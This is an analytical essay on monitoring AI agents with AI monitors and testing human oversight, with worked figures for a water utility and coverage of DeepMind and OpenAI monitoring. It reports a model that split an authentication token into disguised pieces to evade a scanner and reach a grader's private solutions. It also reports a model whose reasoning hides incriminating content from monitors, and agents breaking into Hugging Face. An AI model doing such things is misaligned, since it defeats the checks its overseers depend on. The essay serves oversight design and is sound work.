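Using AI to monitor AI depends on what somebody records. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that keeping every reasoning step and tool call is expensive, and that the record is often split between several companies. For instance, the water utility might have the commands from its leak isolation function, while the supplier keeps the reasoning behind them.

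The monitor uses this material to produce a score, such as an estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely the behaviour is to be harmful, and flags anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones.

A monitor's response to a flagged action should depend on how much damage the action could do. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring the agents that Google uses internally. The plan allows a monitor to review the record of low-risk, reversible actions after a delay, so that people can then repair any harm. The monitor must block the most dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, before they take effect.

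A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that graded them. A scanner recognised an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the code ran, so the scanner never saw the whole token. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the entire run so far. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

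Running a large model over everything an agent does also takes a lot of computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the extra computing for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the small share that looked risky. The system then can't catch harmful actions that the light check misses. If the light check flags 95% of harmful actions and the heavier check recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

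### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the utility's 60 functions take 100,000 actions a day, a little more than one a minute each, and 10 of those actions are harmful. Reviewing every action at 3 minutes each would take 5,000 hours a day. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would send people 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing those 1,009 flags would take about 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for nine people. Only one flag in 112 would mark a harmful action, because there are about 10,000 times as many harmless actions as harmful ones.

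A second monitor with the same rates could check each flag, so that people see only the flags it confirms. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it confirms 8.1 of the 9 real cases and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. People then review about 18 flags a day, which takes under an hour. But an action that confuses one monitor, such as an unusual but legitimate maintenance job, may well confuse the other. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, people still have 508 flags a day to review, which takes about 25 hours.

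The table's last column shows what happens if flags join the same queue as the utility's 30 ordinary requests an hour, with four operators on duty and the usual 5-minute limit.

| Monitors | Flags a day | Harmful actions among them | Review time a day | Requests and flags started late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None | 0.12% |
| One | 1,009 | 9 | 50 hours | About 40% |
| Two, both must flag, independent errors | 18 | 8 | 54 minutes | 0.13% |
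| Two, both must flag, half of the false alarms repeated | 508 | 8 | 25 hours | 3% |
| Two, either can flag, independent errors | 2,000 | 9.9 | 100 hours | The queue keeps growing |

A single monitor would therefore make response times too long, which the fourth operator was meant to prevent. If either of two monitors can raise a flag, they catch nearly everything but create more work than four people can do.

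Requiring both monitors to agree loses about one real case a day, but reviewers might still find more harmful actions in total, because real cases would no longer be rare among the flags. If reviewers missed rare and common cases at the rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in visual searches, they would recognise about 6 of the 9 real cases flagged by one monitor, but 7.5 of the 8.1 flagged by both. Searching pictures differs from reading action logs, so this is only weak evidence.

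The false-alarm rate matters more for staffing than the catch rate. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 109 flags from a single monitor, or five and a half hours of review. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would find about one more real case a day but save no review time. Security teams have long had too many false alarms. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the single monitor in the example does worse, with 99% of its flags false.

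### Whether two monitors make separate mistakes

The saving from a second monitor depends on how often both make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this for language models. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

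similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

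Goel and colleagues then had 9 models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions that make sense with or without a list of options. They calculated the similarity scores from the models' choices on the multiple-choice version. On the open version, the judges had to decide, without seeing the right answer, whether each written answer was correct.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly justified, because the more accurate models also resembled the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the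 Llama model 51%.

A judge that is lenient towards similar models would make a poor monitor for them, even if a different company built it. But recognising a harmful action differs from marking exam answers, because a monitor can often check an action's effects, while a judge that can't answer a chemistry question itself has no other way to check a model's answer.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. This agrees with what Kim, Garg and colleagues found for wrong answers in general.

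Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. It measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it shows a correlation without proving that similarity causes the leniency. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Those that laboratories monitor in 2026 are far more capable, so applying the trend to them is extrapolation.

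### Choosing the second check

A different model is the easiest second check to buy, but its errors may still overlap with the first model's. The utility can measure part of this overlap by running both candidates on a day of its own logs and counting the false alarms they share. A day with 1,000 false alarms is enough for a fairly precise estimate. Shared misses are much harder to count, because nobody knows about an action that both monitors overlooked.

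Giving the monitors different inputs probably adds more, though none of these studies measured the effect. Suppose one monitor reads the pump scheduler's plan and its reasoning, and the other sees only the reservoir levels and the flow in the pipes. A plausible explanation for a bad plan might convince the first monitor, but the second would not see it and would notice the problem once the levels began to drift. That delay is acceptable for a reservoir that takes 6 hours to drain, but too long for chlorine dosing, where the window is 4 minutes.

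Simple fixed rules can reduce the work before any AI is involved. If 80,000 of the 100,000 actions can't do harm because they only read data that isn't secret, a rule can exclude them from monitoring. The monitor then checks 20,000 actions and produces about 209 flags, which take 10.5 hours to review instead of 50. This assumes that the rule excludes none of the 10 harmful actions and that the monitor's error rates stay the same. The false-alarm rate might rise, since the remaining actions look riskier.

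Fixed rules can also block harmful actions, but only if the AI system can't get around them. The scanner that OpenAI's model evaded applied a fixed rule, and it failed because it looked for a pattern in text that the model could rearrange. A limit on the chlorine dose is much harder to get around, because rewording a command doesn't change the amount of chlorine. Rules are therefore strongest where they limit physical quantities or permissions.

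Monitoring is useful even alongside effective rules and restricted permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that restrictions work only for failures someone has predicted, while monitoring can catch others. But a monitor still has to recognise an unexpected failure as harmful, and its catch rate and false-alarm rate on known problems don't show how often it will. Engineers can list the chlorine controller's dangerous outputs in advance, so the limit provides most of the protection. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can fail in many more ways, so monitoring adds more.

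### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI monitor their agents

Google DeepMind's roadmap treats the company's own AI agents as possible insider threats. Other AI systems, which the company trusts, review an agent's reasoning, actions and plans. The required safeguards depend on what a model can do. There are four levels of detection, based on how well the model can hide its behaviour, and three levels of response, based on how much harm it could cause.

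Shah and Flynn say the company measures three things: coverage (the fraction of activity monitored), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour caught) and the time to respond. Coverage and recall multiply, so a monitor that covers 80% of activity and detects 90% of the misaligned behaviour within it catches at most 72% of the total if that behaviour is spread evenly. It catches less if the behaviour is concentrated in unmonitored activity.

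DeepMind has used a prototype monitor to review a million tasks by coding agents after the fact and send suspicious events to people. Most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to reach the user's goal, without adversarial intent. These flags aren't necessarily false alarms, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can still do harm, such as deleting a database. DeepMind has used the findings to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents, which lets staff respond to problems such as unintended data deletion as they emerge.

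Shah and Flynn don't give recall, false-alarm rates or the amount of human review, so outsiders can't tell how well the prototype works. A false-alarm rate of 1% per task would produce 10,000 false flags over a million tasks, which would take 500 hours to review at 3 minutes each.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in 2026, the year its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its previous system didn't cover every run in which its models used tools. According to OpenAI, the new system uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events, using more computing power at each stage. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. That may be soon enough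 to stop an agent that needs hours to escape its test environment, but it is too late to undo a password leak, so automatic limits are still needed.

OpenAI tested the monitor for long-running models by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI doesn't give the numbers. It judged all the misses to be low severity. One was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out before running. A reviewer who rated severity by what could have happened might have rated it higher. The monitor's first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has continued tuning it to interrupt users less often.

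GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. It also says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths. A sufficiently capable model may also be able to evade its monitors, as Astra sometimes did when testers instructed it to try.

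This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That could mean Astra behaves better, or that its reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour. If a monitor caught 45% of misbehaviour instead of 90%, it would raise half as many correct flags even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect security boundaries, which is separate evidence that it behaves better. But a company that tracks only the number of flags could conclude that a model is safer when the monitor is just catching less of its misbehaviour.

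### Matching flags to the operator's workload

Most systems decide what to send a person based on the risk of the case. Conklin and colleagues propose also considering how busy the person is. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat control system and also has to watch for intrusions in a network of nearly a thousand nodes. An AI system analyses unusual activity and produces step-by-step explanations for the technician to review.

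Others have estimated workload from heart rate or brain activity, which requires sensors on the body. Conklin and colleagues would use data that the submarine already collects. More than 15 tracked contacts, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high workload. The system would then choose one of four actions for each case:

- handle it automatically and keep a record
- ask the technician to check the single riskiest step
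- ask for a review of the whole explanation
- send it to a team on shore, if the submarine can communicate

As the technician gets busier, a case has to be more important before it reaches them. The display could therefore go quiet during a crisis, when an intrusion would do the most harm. To counter this, the design includes a separate estimate of how exposed the network is to attack. When outside connections are active, the system lowers the threshold for interrupting, even if the technician is busy.

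Nobody has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues describe a design and candidate rules. Their central claim is that data about the surroundings can predict when people review cases less well, which they call "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". A test would have to compare the cases reviewers miss under different conditions and show that using the submarine's data works better than using the AI system's confidence alone.

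The idea would be easier to apply at the water utility, where the number of open requests already shows how busy people are. Four operators have 240 minutes in an hour, and keeping them below 70% busy allows 168 minutes of work. Ordinary requests take 90 of those minutes and glances at the functions take 40, which leaves 38, enough for 12 flags. In a busy hour with 45 requests, there is no time for any. A single monitor would produce 42 flags an hour, so most would have to wait or go to a log even on a quiet day.

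The utility then has to decide what a function does while its flag awaits review. A suspicious pump schedule can run for another hour, but a suspicious valve closure should not. Routing flags by workload suits those that can wait. Sending the others to a second control room would help more than raising the threshold.

Conklin and colleagues warn that operators may also come to rely on the system's choices. They propose keeping every automatically handled case for later audit, and regularly making people review some cases that the system would otherwise have handled alone. These reviews take time, but they give people practice and can reveal cases that the system should have sent to them.

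### One more function to oversee

The argument for AI monitors is that agents can act too quickly and too often for people to check. Fortune (2026) notes that agents might act far faster and at greater scale than a rogue employee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene among the failures organisations should prepare for. Having people read a random sample of actions instead finds very little when harm is rare. With 50 hours a day, reviewers could read 1,000 of the utility's 100,000 daily actions, and that sample would include a harmful one about once every ten days. If they spent the same time on the actions the monitor flags, they would read nine harmful ones a day.

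However, the monitor is itself an AI system that can fail, so it is one more function to oversee, and it is connected to all the others. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, a monitoring program, crashed the machines Falcon was supposed to protect. A monitor with permission to stop all 60 functions could stop them all by mistake, and an attacker who controlled it could do the same on purpose. The monitor therefore belongs in the utility's list of functions, with its own model, supplier, update channel and safe state.

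The monitor's permissions should be narrow. If it could block any action by itself, with a 1% false-alarm rate it would wrongly block 1,000 actions a day. If it could block only the 200 or so most dangerous actions, such as closing a main valve, it would wrongly block about two. The utility would also have to decide what happens when the monitor goes down. Functions with fixed limits, such as chlorine dosing, can carry on without it, while an agent that changes the utility's software can wait until the monitor is running again.

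A monitor can also fail silently. People would soon notice if a monitor that raises 42 flags an hour stopped, but the accurate pair of monitors raises only 18 flags a day and would go four hours without a flag by chance about 5% of the time. A simple remedy is to send each monitor a dummy action every ten minutes that it should always flag, and have an ordinary timer sound an alarm if the flag doesn't arrive. The timer can detect a complete breakdown without another monitor above each one. It can't detect a monitor that still recognises the dummy action but has become worse at recognising real ones.

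For the utility, whether a monitor saves work depends mostly on false alarms. The operators' glances at the 60 functions take 16 hours of work a day. Reviewing the flags from two monitors with independent errors would take less than an hour, so the monitors could replace many of the glances and free time for requests. If the monitors shared half of their false alarms, reviewing the flags would take 25 hours, more than the glances take now. Before it removes any glances, the utility should run the monitors for a few weeks without letting them interrupt operators or block actions, and count their false alarms. Even then, it should keep some of the glances, because operators who look only at what a monitor flags will gradually lose their sense of how the network normally behaves.

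## Testing whether the oversight works

Staffing calculations assume that operators notice requests promptly and understand what they see. Anyone deciding whether to accept an oversight arrangement needs evidence of this from the operators themselves. The most direct evidence comes from *seeded faults*, which testers plant in a simulator or under safe conditions to see whether an operator finds them.

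### What to measure

An operator can find a fault and still respond too late or in the wrong way, so a test needs more than one measure. The table applies six measures to one seeded fault, in which the water utility's leak isolation function wrongly classifies a healthy main as burst and requests approval to close its valves.

| Measure | How to score it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded faults found | Faults recognised, divided by faults planted | The operator sees that the main is intact |
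| Time to a correct intervention | From the first visible sign to the right action | The operator rejects the request before minute 14, when the valves would start closing automatically |
| Success of the intervention | Whether the action would have prevented the harm | The valves stay open and homes keep their water |
| Wrong interventions | Actions against functions that were working properly | On another day, the operator rejects a request about a real burst |
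| Performance late in a shift | The first four measures, in the last two hours | The same fault at 5 a.m. |
| Performance during a burst of requests | The first four measures, with many requests waiting | The same fault a minute after 40 functions lose their data feed |

Testers should count the interventions that came too late, because an average time can look safe even when many of them did.

Wrong interventions matter because an operator who rejected every request would catch every seeded fault of this kind. Suppose the function sends 1,000 requests to close valves, 20 of them for healthy mains. Operators reject 18 of those 20, preventing 18 needless cut-offs, but they also reject 30 of the 980 genuine requests, allowing 30 floods. If a flood does as much harm as a cut-off, the function would do better without the operators. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" for the most demanding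 form of oversight, in which the person and the AI system together outperform either one alone. Testing for synergy means also running the same cases without an operator.

Testers should also score faults that produce a request separately from those that don't. If the pump scheduler drains a reservoir while its own status looks normal, an operator can find out only by checking the level. A good score on requests is little evidence that operators will catch a fault like this.

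The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the function fails. If leak isolation makes two dangerous mistakes a year, operators who miss 5% of them will let one through every ten years on average. Operators who miss 1% will let one through every 50 years. The utility should set its maximum miss rate before it sees any results.

### How many faults to plant

If operators miss a share *m* of faults, the probability that they find *n* in a row is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 faults, this is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. A team that misses 5% or more would therefore find all 59 less than one time in 20. If a team does find them all, the result supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For any other limit, the number of faults is

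n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), rounded up

A limit of 1% requires 299 faults. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers, 60 for a 5% limit and 300 for a 1% limit. The 95% describes how reliably the test exposes poor teams, not how likely it is that a team that passed is good.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good teams. Allowing one or two misses makes it fairer, but it takes more faults.

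| Misses allowed | Faults needed for a 5% limit | Faults needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a team with a true miss rate of 1% passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

Someone has to set both numbers in advance and limit the retries. A team that misses 5% of faults has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-fault test in one attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

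The calculation assumes that every fault has the same chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, but operators and conditions differ. If one of the utility's 17 operators misses everything and the other 16 miss nothing, the overall miss rate is 5.9%, yet a test that skips that operator finds no misses. If testers divide 59 faults among quiet days, busy days, quiet nights and busy nights, each condition gets about 15. Catching all 15 supports only the conclusion that the miss rate in that condition is below 18%, so a serious weakness on busy nights could go undetected even if operators catch all 59 faults. Supporting the 5% limit in each condition takes four times 59, or 236 faults.

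The seeded faults also have to resemble real ones. Testers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and 59 versions of a stuck sensor test only whether overseers can detect a stuck sensor. Testers can get a better mixture from past incidents, near misses and faults suggested by people outside the design team, but no sample covers failures that nobody has imagined, and the confidence level doesn't account for this uncertainty.

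### Operators who expect a test

People who know they are being tested look harder and expect a fault. In the sabotage study that Long and colleagues cited, developers who had received an explicit warning were much less likely to accept the malicious code. The miss rate in an announced exercise is therefore likely to be lower than the rate during routine work.

The utility can instead spread seeded faults over normal shifts without announcing them. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards. With four operators on each of three eight-hour shifts, two seeded faults a day would complete a 59-fault test in a month, and each operator would meet one about every six shifts. A 299-fault test would take ten a day to complete in a month, nearly one per operator per shift, and operators would soon expect them.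 Regular seeding also makes faults more common, which helps people find them, so the measured detection rate holds only while the seeding continues.

Testing operators with simulated faults during live shifts requires precautions. The test software should change only what the operator sees and intercept any command the operator sends in response, since closing a valve over a simulated leak would cut off homes. It should cancel the test at once if a real fault appears. Operators may start to dismiss odd readings as probable tests, so every dismissal should count as a miss. Chlorine faults should be tested in a simulator rather than on live shifts.

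### NuScale's control room

NuScale Power, a US company, designed a nuclear plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to 12 people, and the staffing table in those rules covers at most two reactors per control room. In 2015, NuScale proposed six operators for the whole plant. It tested a six-person crew in three scenarios chosen for their high workload and risk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says NuScale reviewed those results and then ran a further study with three operators.

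The case for a crew of three began with task analysis, which lists what a crew has to do in each situation, who does it and how long it takes. NuScale wanted to drop the shift technical advisor, a post the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island to give crews independent engineering advice. According to the NRC's safety evaluation, published with NuScale's staffing plan (NuScale, 2021), the company reviewed the advisor's 32 tasks. Most duplicated the control room supervisor's work, and NuScale reassigned the others within the crew.

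NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) describes the simulator trials, held in Oregon in May 2019. Two three-person crews each worked through three scenarios. In one, a module suffered core damage that the crew could not prevent, which was meant to put them under stress. Another combined a serious event on one module with trouble on a second. In the third, a single event affected all the modules, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale kept the scenario files on one computer, locked the printouts away and gave both crews the same scenario on the same day. Four observers watched each trial.

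Both crews completed every time-limited task on time. The only unfinished task was administrative, and the crews had put it aside to deal with a fault. Average workload for the three roles ranged from 10 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest score was 80, for one supervisor's frustration during a scenario. Answers to questions about the plant's state were 97% correct on average.

In May 2021, the NRC accepted a minimum crew of three for up to 12 modules, without the technical advisor. NuScale's test report had concluded that one senior operator and two reactor operators were enough, but the accepted plan has two senior operators and one reactor operator, so a second senior person can check the supervisor's decisions.

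The trials are weak statistical evidence. Six successes in six trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 39%, and even that assumes the trials were independent, though only two crews took part. The participants knew they were being tested, had all done an earlier round of trials and had just had 30 hours of simulator practice. All three crew members were in the room at the start of every scenario, although the plan lets one of them be elsewhere on the site. The public version of the report also blanks out the completion times, so outsiders can't check the margins.

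The NRC's decision is still reasonable because it rests mostly on the reactor's design, which NuScale had made less dependent on operators before it reduced their number. In the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand, nobody needs to do anything. For rarer accidents, the analysis relies on only two human actions, and one operator has plenty of time to perform either from the control room.

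The approval also has written conditions: it holds only if the plant still needs no operator action in design accidents and the important actions remain few, obvious and possible for one person. These conditions soon mattered, because the simulator had modelled 50-megawatt modules and NuScale was already planning larger ones. The design that later passed NRC review has 77-megawatt modules, according to Power Magazine. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan among the approved reports, although the NRC noted in its review of that design that the human factors work was not yet complete. If larger modules turned out to require more from their operators, the old trials would no longer be enough.

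### When an update changes the function

Much of NuScale's method would suit the water utility. The utility can list its operators' tasks, choose the hardest plausible combinations of faults, set pass marks beforehand, keep the scenarios secret and use observers who had no part in the design. It has one advantage over NuScale, because its simulator can run the same AI software as the real network, while NuScale had no finished plant to compare its simulator with.

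A single approval may not remain valid, because an AI system can change after it is approved. A reactor's physics stay the same for decades, but a supplier can replace the model behind the pump scheduler overnight. An AI agent with a memory can also change without any update, so Richard and colleagues argue that evidence about such systems should have a named owner and defined conditions under which it expires.

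A full test after every update would be slow, so the utility needs a rule for when to repeat it. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Nanda Min Htin, points to a model from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers agree on future changes in advance if they describe each planned change, provide a method for validating it and assess its risks. The utility could replay its recorded faults through each new version and compare the resulting requests with earlier ones. If the requests, their timing and the failures look the same, the earlier test results can stand until they expire, say after six months. If the function can take new actions, fails in a new way or its explanations change, the operators need a new test. Replaying old faults can't reveal a new kind of failure, so the utility should also run the update for a while without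 letting it control anything.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. They must allow the person overseeing the system to:

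- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so a European version of the example utility would be a deployer and its suppliers would be providers.

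These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, including water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices.

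Article 14 sets no minimum share of faults that people must find, no response time and no limit on the number of systems per person. Its only rule on the number of overseers requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, with some exceptions. The Act requires providers to declare the accuracy of the AI system, but doesn't require anyone to declare that of its overseers. A provider could therefore supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance without finding out whether operators press the button in time.

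Htin complains that such laws require people to be present without making sure they are capable of oversight. This is a little unfair to the Act, which mentions competence, training and over-reliance, but it does lack a measure of that capability. Manheim and Homewood note that the Act assumes oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define oversight. Those bodies could still fill the gap by asking for results from seeded-fault tests.

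### The argument that oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice from the algorithms and override good advice. Because the policies treat oversight as protection anyway, agencies can adopt flawed systems that would otherwise be hard to defend. When such a system does harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error instead of the agency and the vendor.

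Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" and cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The case supports Green's point about blame better than his point about ability. US accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, but they criticised Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency.

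Whether an imperfect overseer is better than none depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. Suppose an AI system would cause ten serious harms a year by itself and its operators prevent six. If the agency would have used the system anyway, oversight has prevented those six harms. But if the agency would never have approved the system without a human overseer, the rule has made the other four possible, and they should be compared with the number of harms the old procedure caused.

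Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on bail or benefits, where a mistake can take years to discover, if anyone ever discovers it. Control room operators can tell from a reservoir's level within hours that a pump schedule is bad. His evidence therefore can't show that these operators will fail, though the results on permission prompts for coding agents suggest that the problem isn't confined to government.

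To address the blame problem, Htin would keep human oversight but change who is legally responsible. An organisation would be negligent if it put a person in charge without designing the work around human limits, or without training that person for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognised risk standard, which would count as evidence of reasonable care. This would protect operators better than the present rules do. However, test results would be stronger evidence of care, because a company can follow a risk standard on paper without knowing how many faults its operators miss.

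Green proposes a two-stage remedy. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight but judge it by its results, and they also warn that it can create an illusion of control. Both positions imply testing oversight before relying on it, so they differ less in practice than they first appear to. The first stage of Green's remedy would also work for a water utility. Public review of every function would be slow, but it seems reasonable for functions that could poison people.

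### After a failed test

The missed faults usually indicate what to change. If operators find 98% of faults on quiet shifts and 80% on busy ones, the utility should give each operator fewer functions. Adding a fifth operator would reduce the number of functions each one oversees from 15 to 12. If operators miss as large a share of faults on quiet shifts as on busy ones, extra people will probably help little, and the displays or the training need work instead.

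Slower operation helps when operators make the right decision too late. The utility could keep its reservoirs fuller, so that a bad pump schedule takes 8 hours to drain one instead of 6, though it would save less on electricity. A company could make its AI agents wait an hour before any deletion takes effect. Some deadlines can't be extended this way. For example, running the software more slowly doesn't slow the flooding from a burst main.

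The utility can also give a function less autonomy by narrowing its limits or requiring approval for more of its actions, though more approvals mean more work for operators. If ten functions each sent twice as many requests, the total would rise from 30 to 35 an hour, and with four operators the share of requests started late would rise from 0.12% to 0.28%. That is tolerable, but the same change to all 60 functions would raise the total to 60 an hour. Letting the function only advise, while a person or a conventional controller acts, avoids the extra approvals but gives up much of the benefit of automation.

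After any of these changes, the operators need another test with new faults. If the function still fails, the utility shouldn't deploy it or, if it is already in use, should withdraw it and return to conventional controls. Stopping is hardest to accept after the utility has spent the money, so it should decide before the first test which result would end the project and who has the authority to end it.

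Regulators could also limit how many AI agents one person may run. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits on the agents as a group rather than a fixed number per person. It would cap what the agents may do in total and set rules on whether and how often an agent may copy itself. The person legally responsible for the agents would write the permitted actions in advance as rules that software enforces, which would let one person govern far more actions. The paper promotes its authors' own system and lists empirical validation among the open questions.

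Limits on copying would be useful under any cap, because ten permitted agents could otherwise each start a hundred more. But a single cap for everyone would be crude, since an agent that sorts invoices needs far less attention than one that closes water mains. The rule for reactors is a better model, because it starts from one operator per reactor and requires a company that wants fewer operators to present evidence. A regulator could set a low default number of safety-critical functions per operator and let an organisation exceed it after passing a test at the higher number. The utility's operators, who were tested with 15 functions each, would have to pass again with 20 before the utility could remove the fourth seat.
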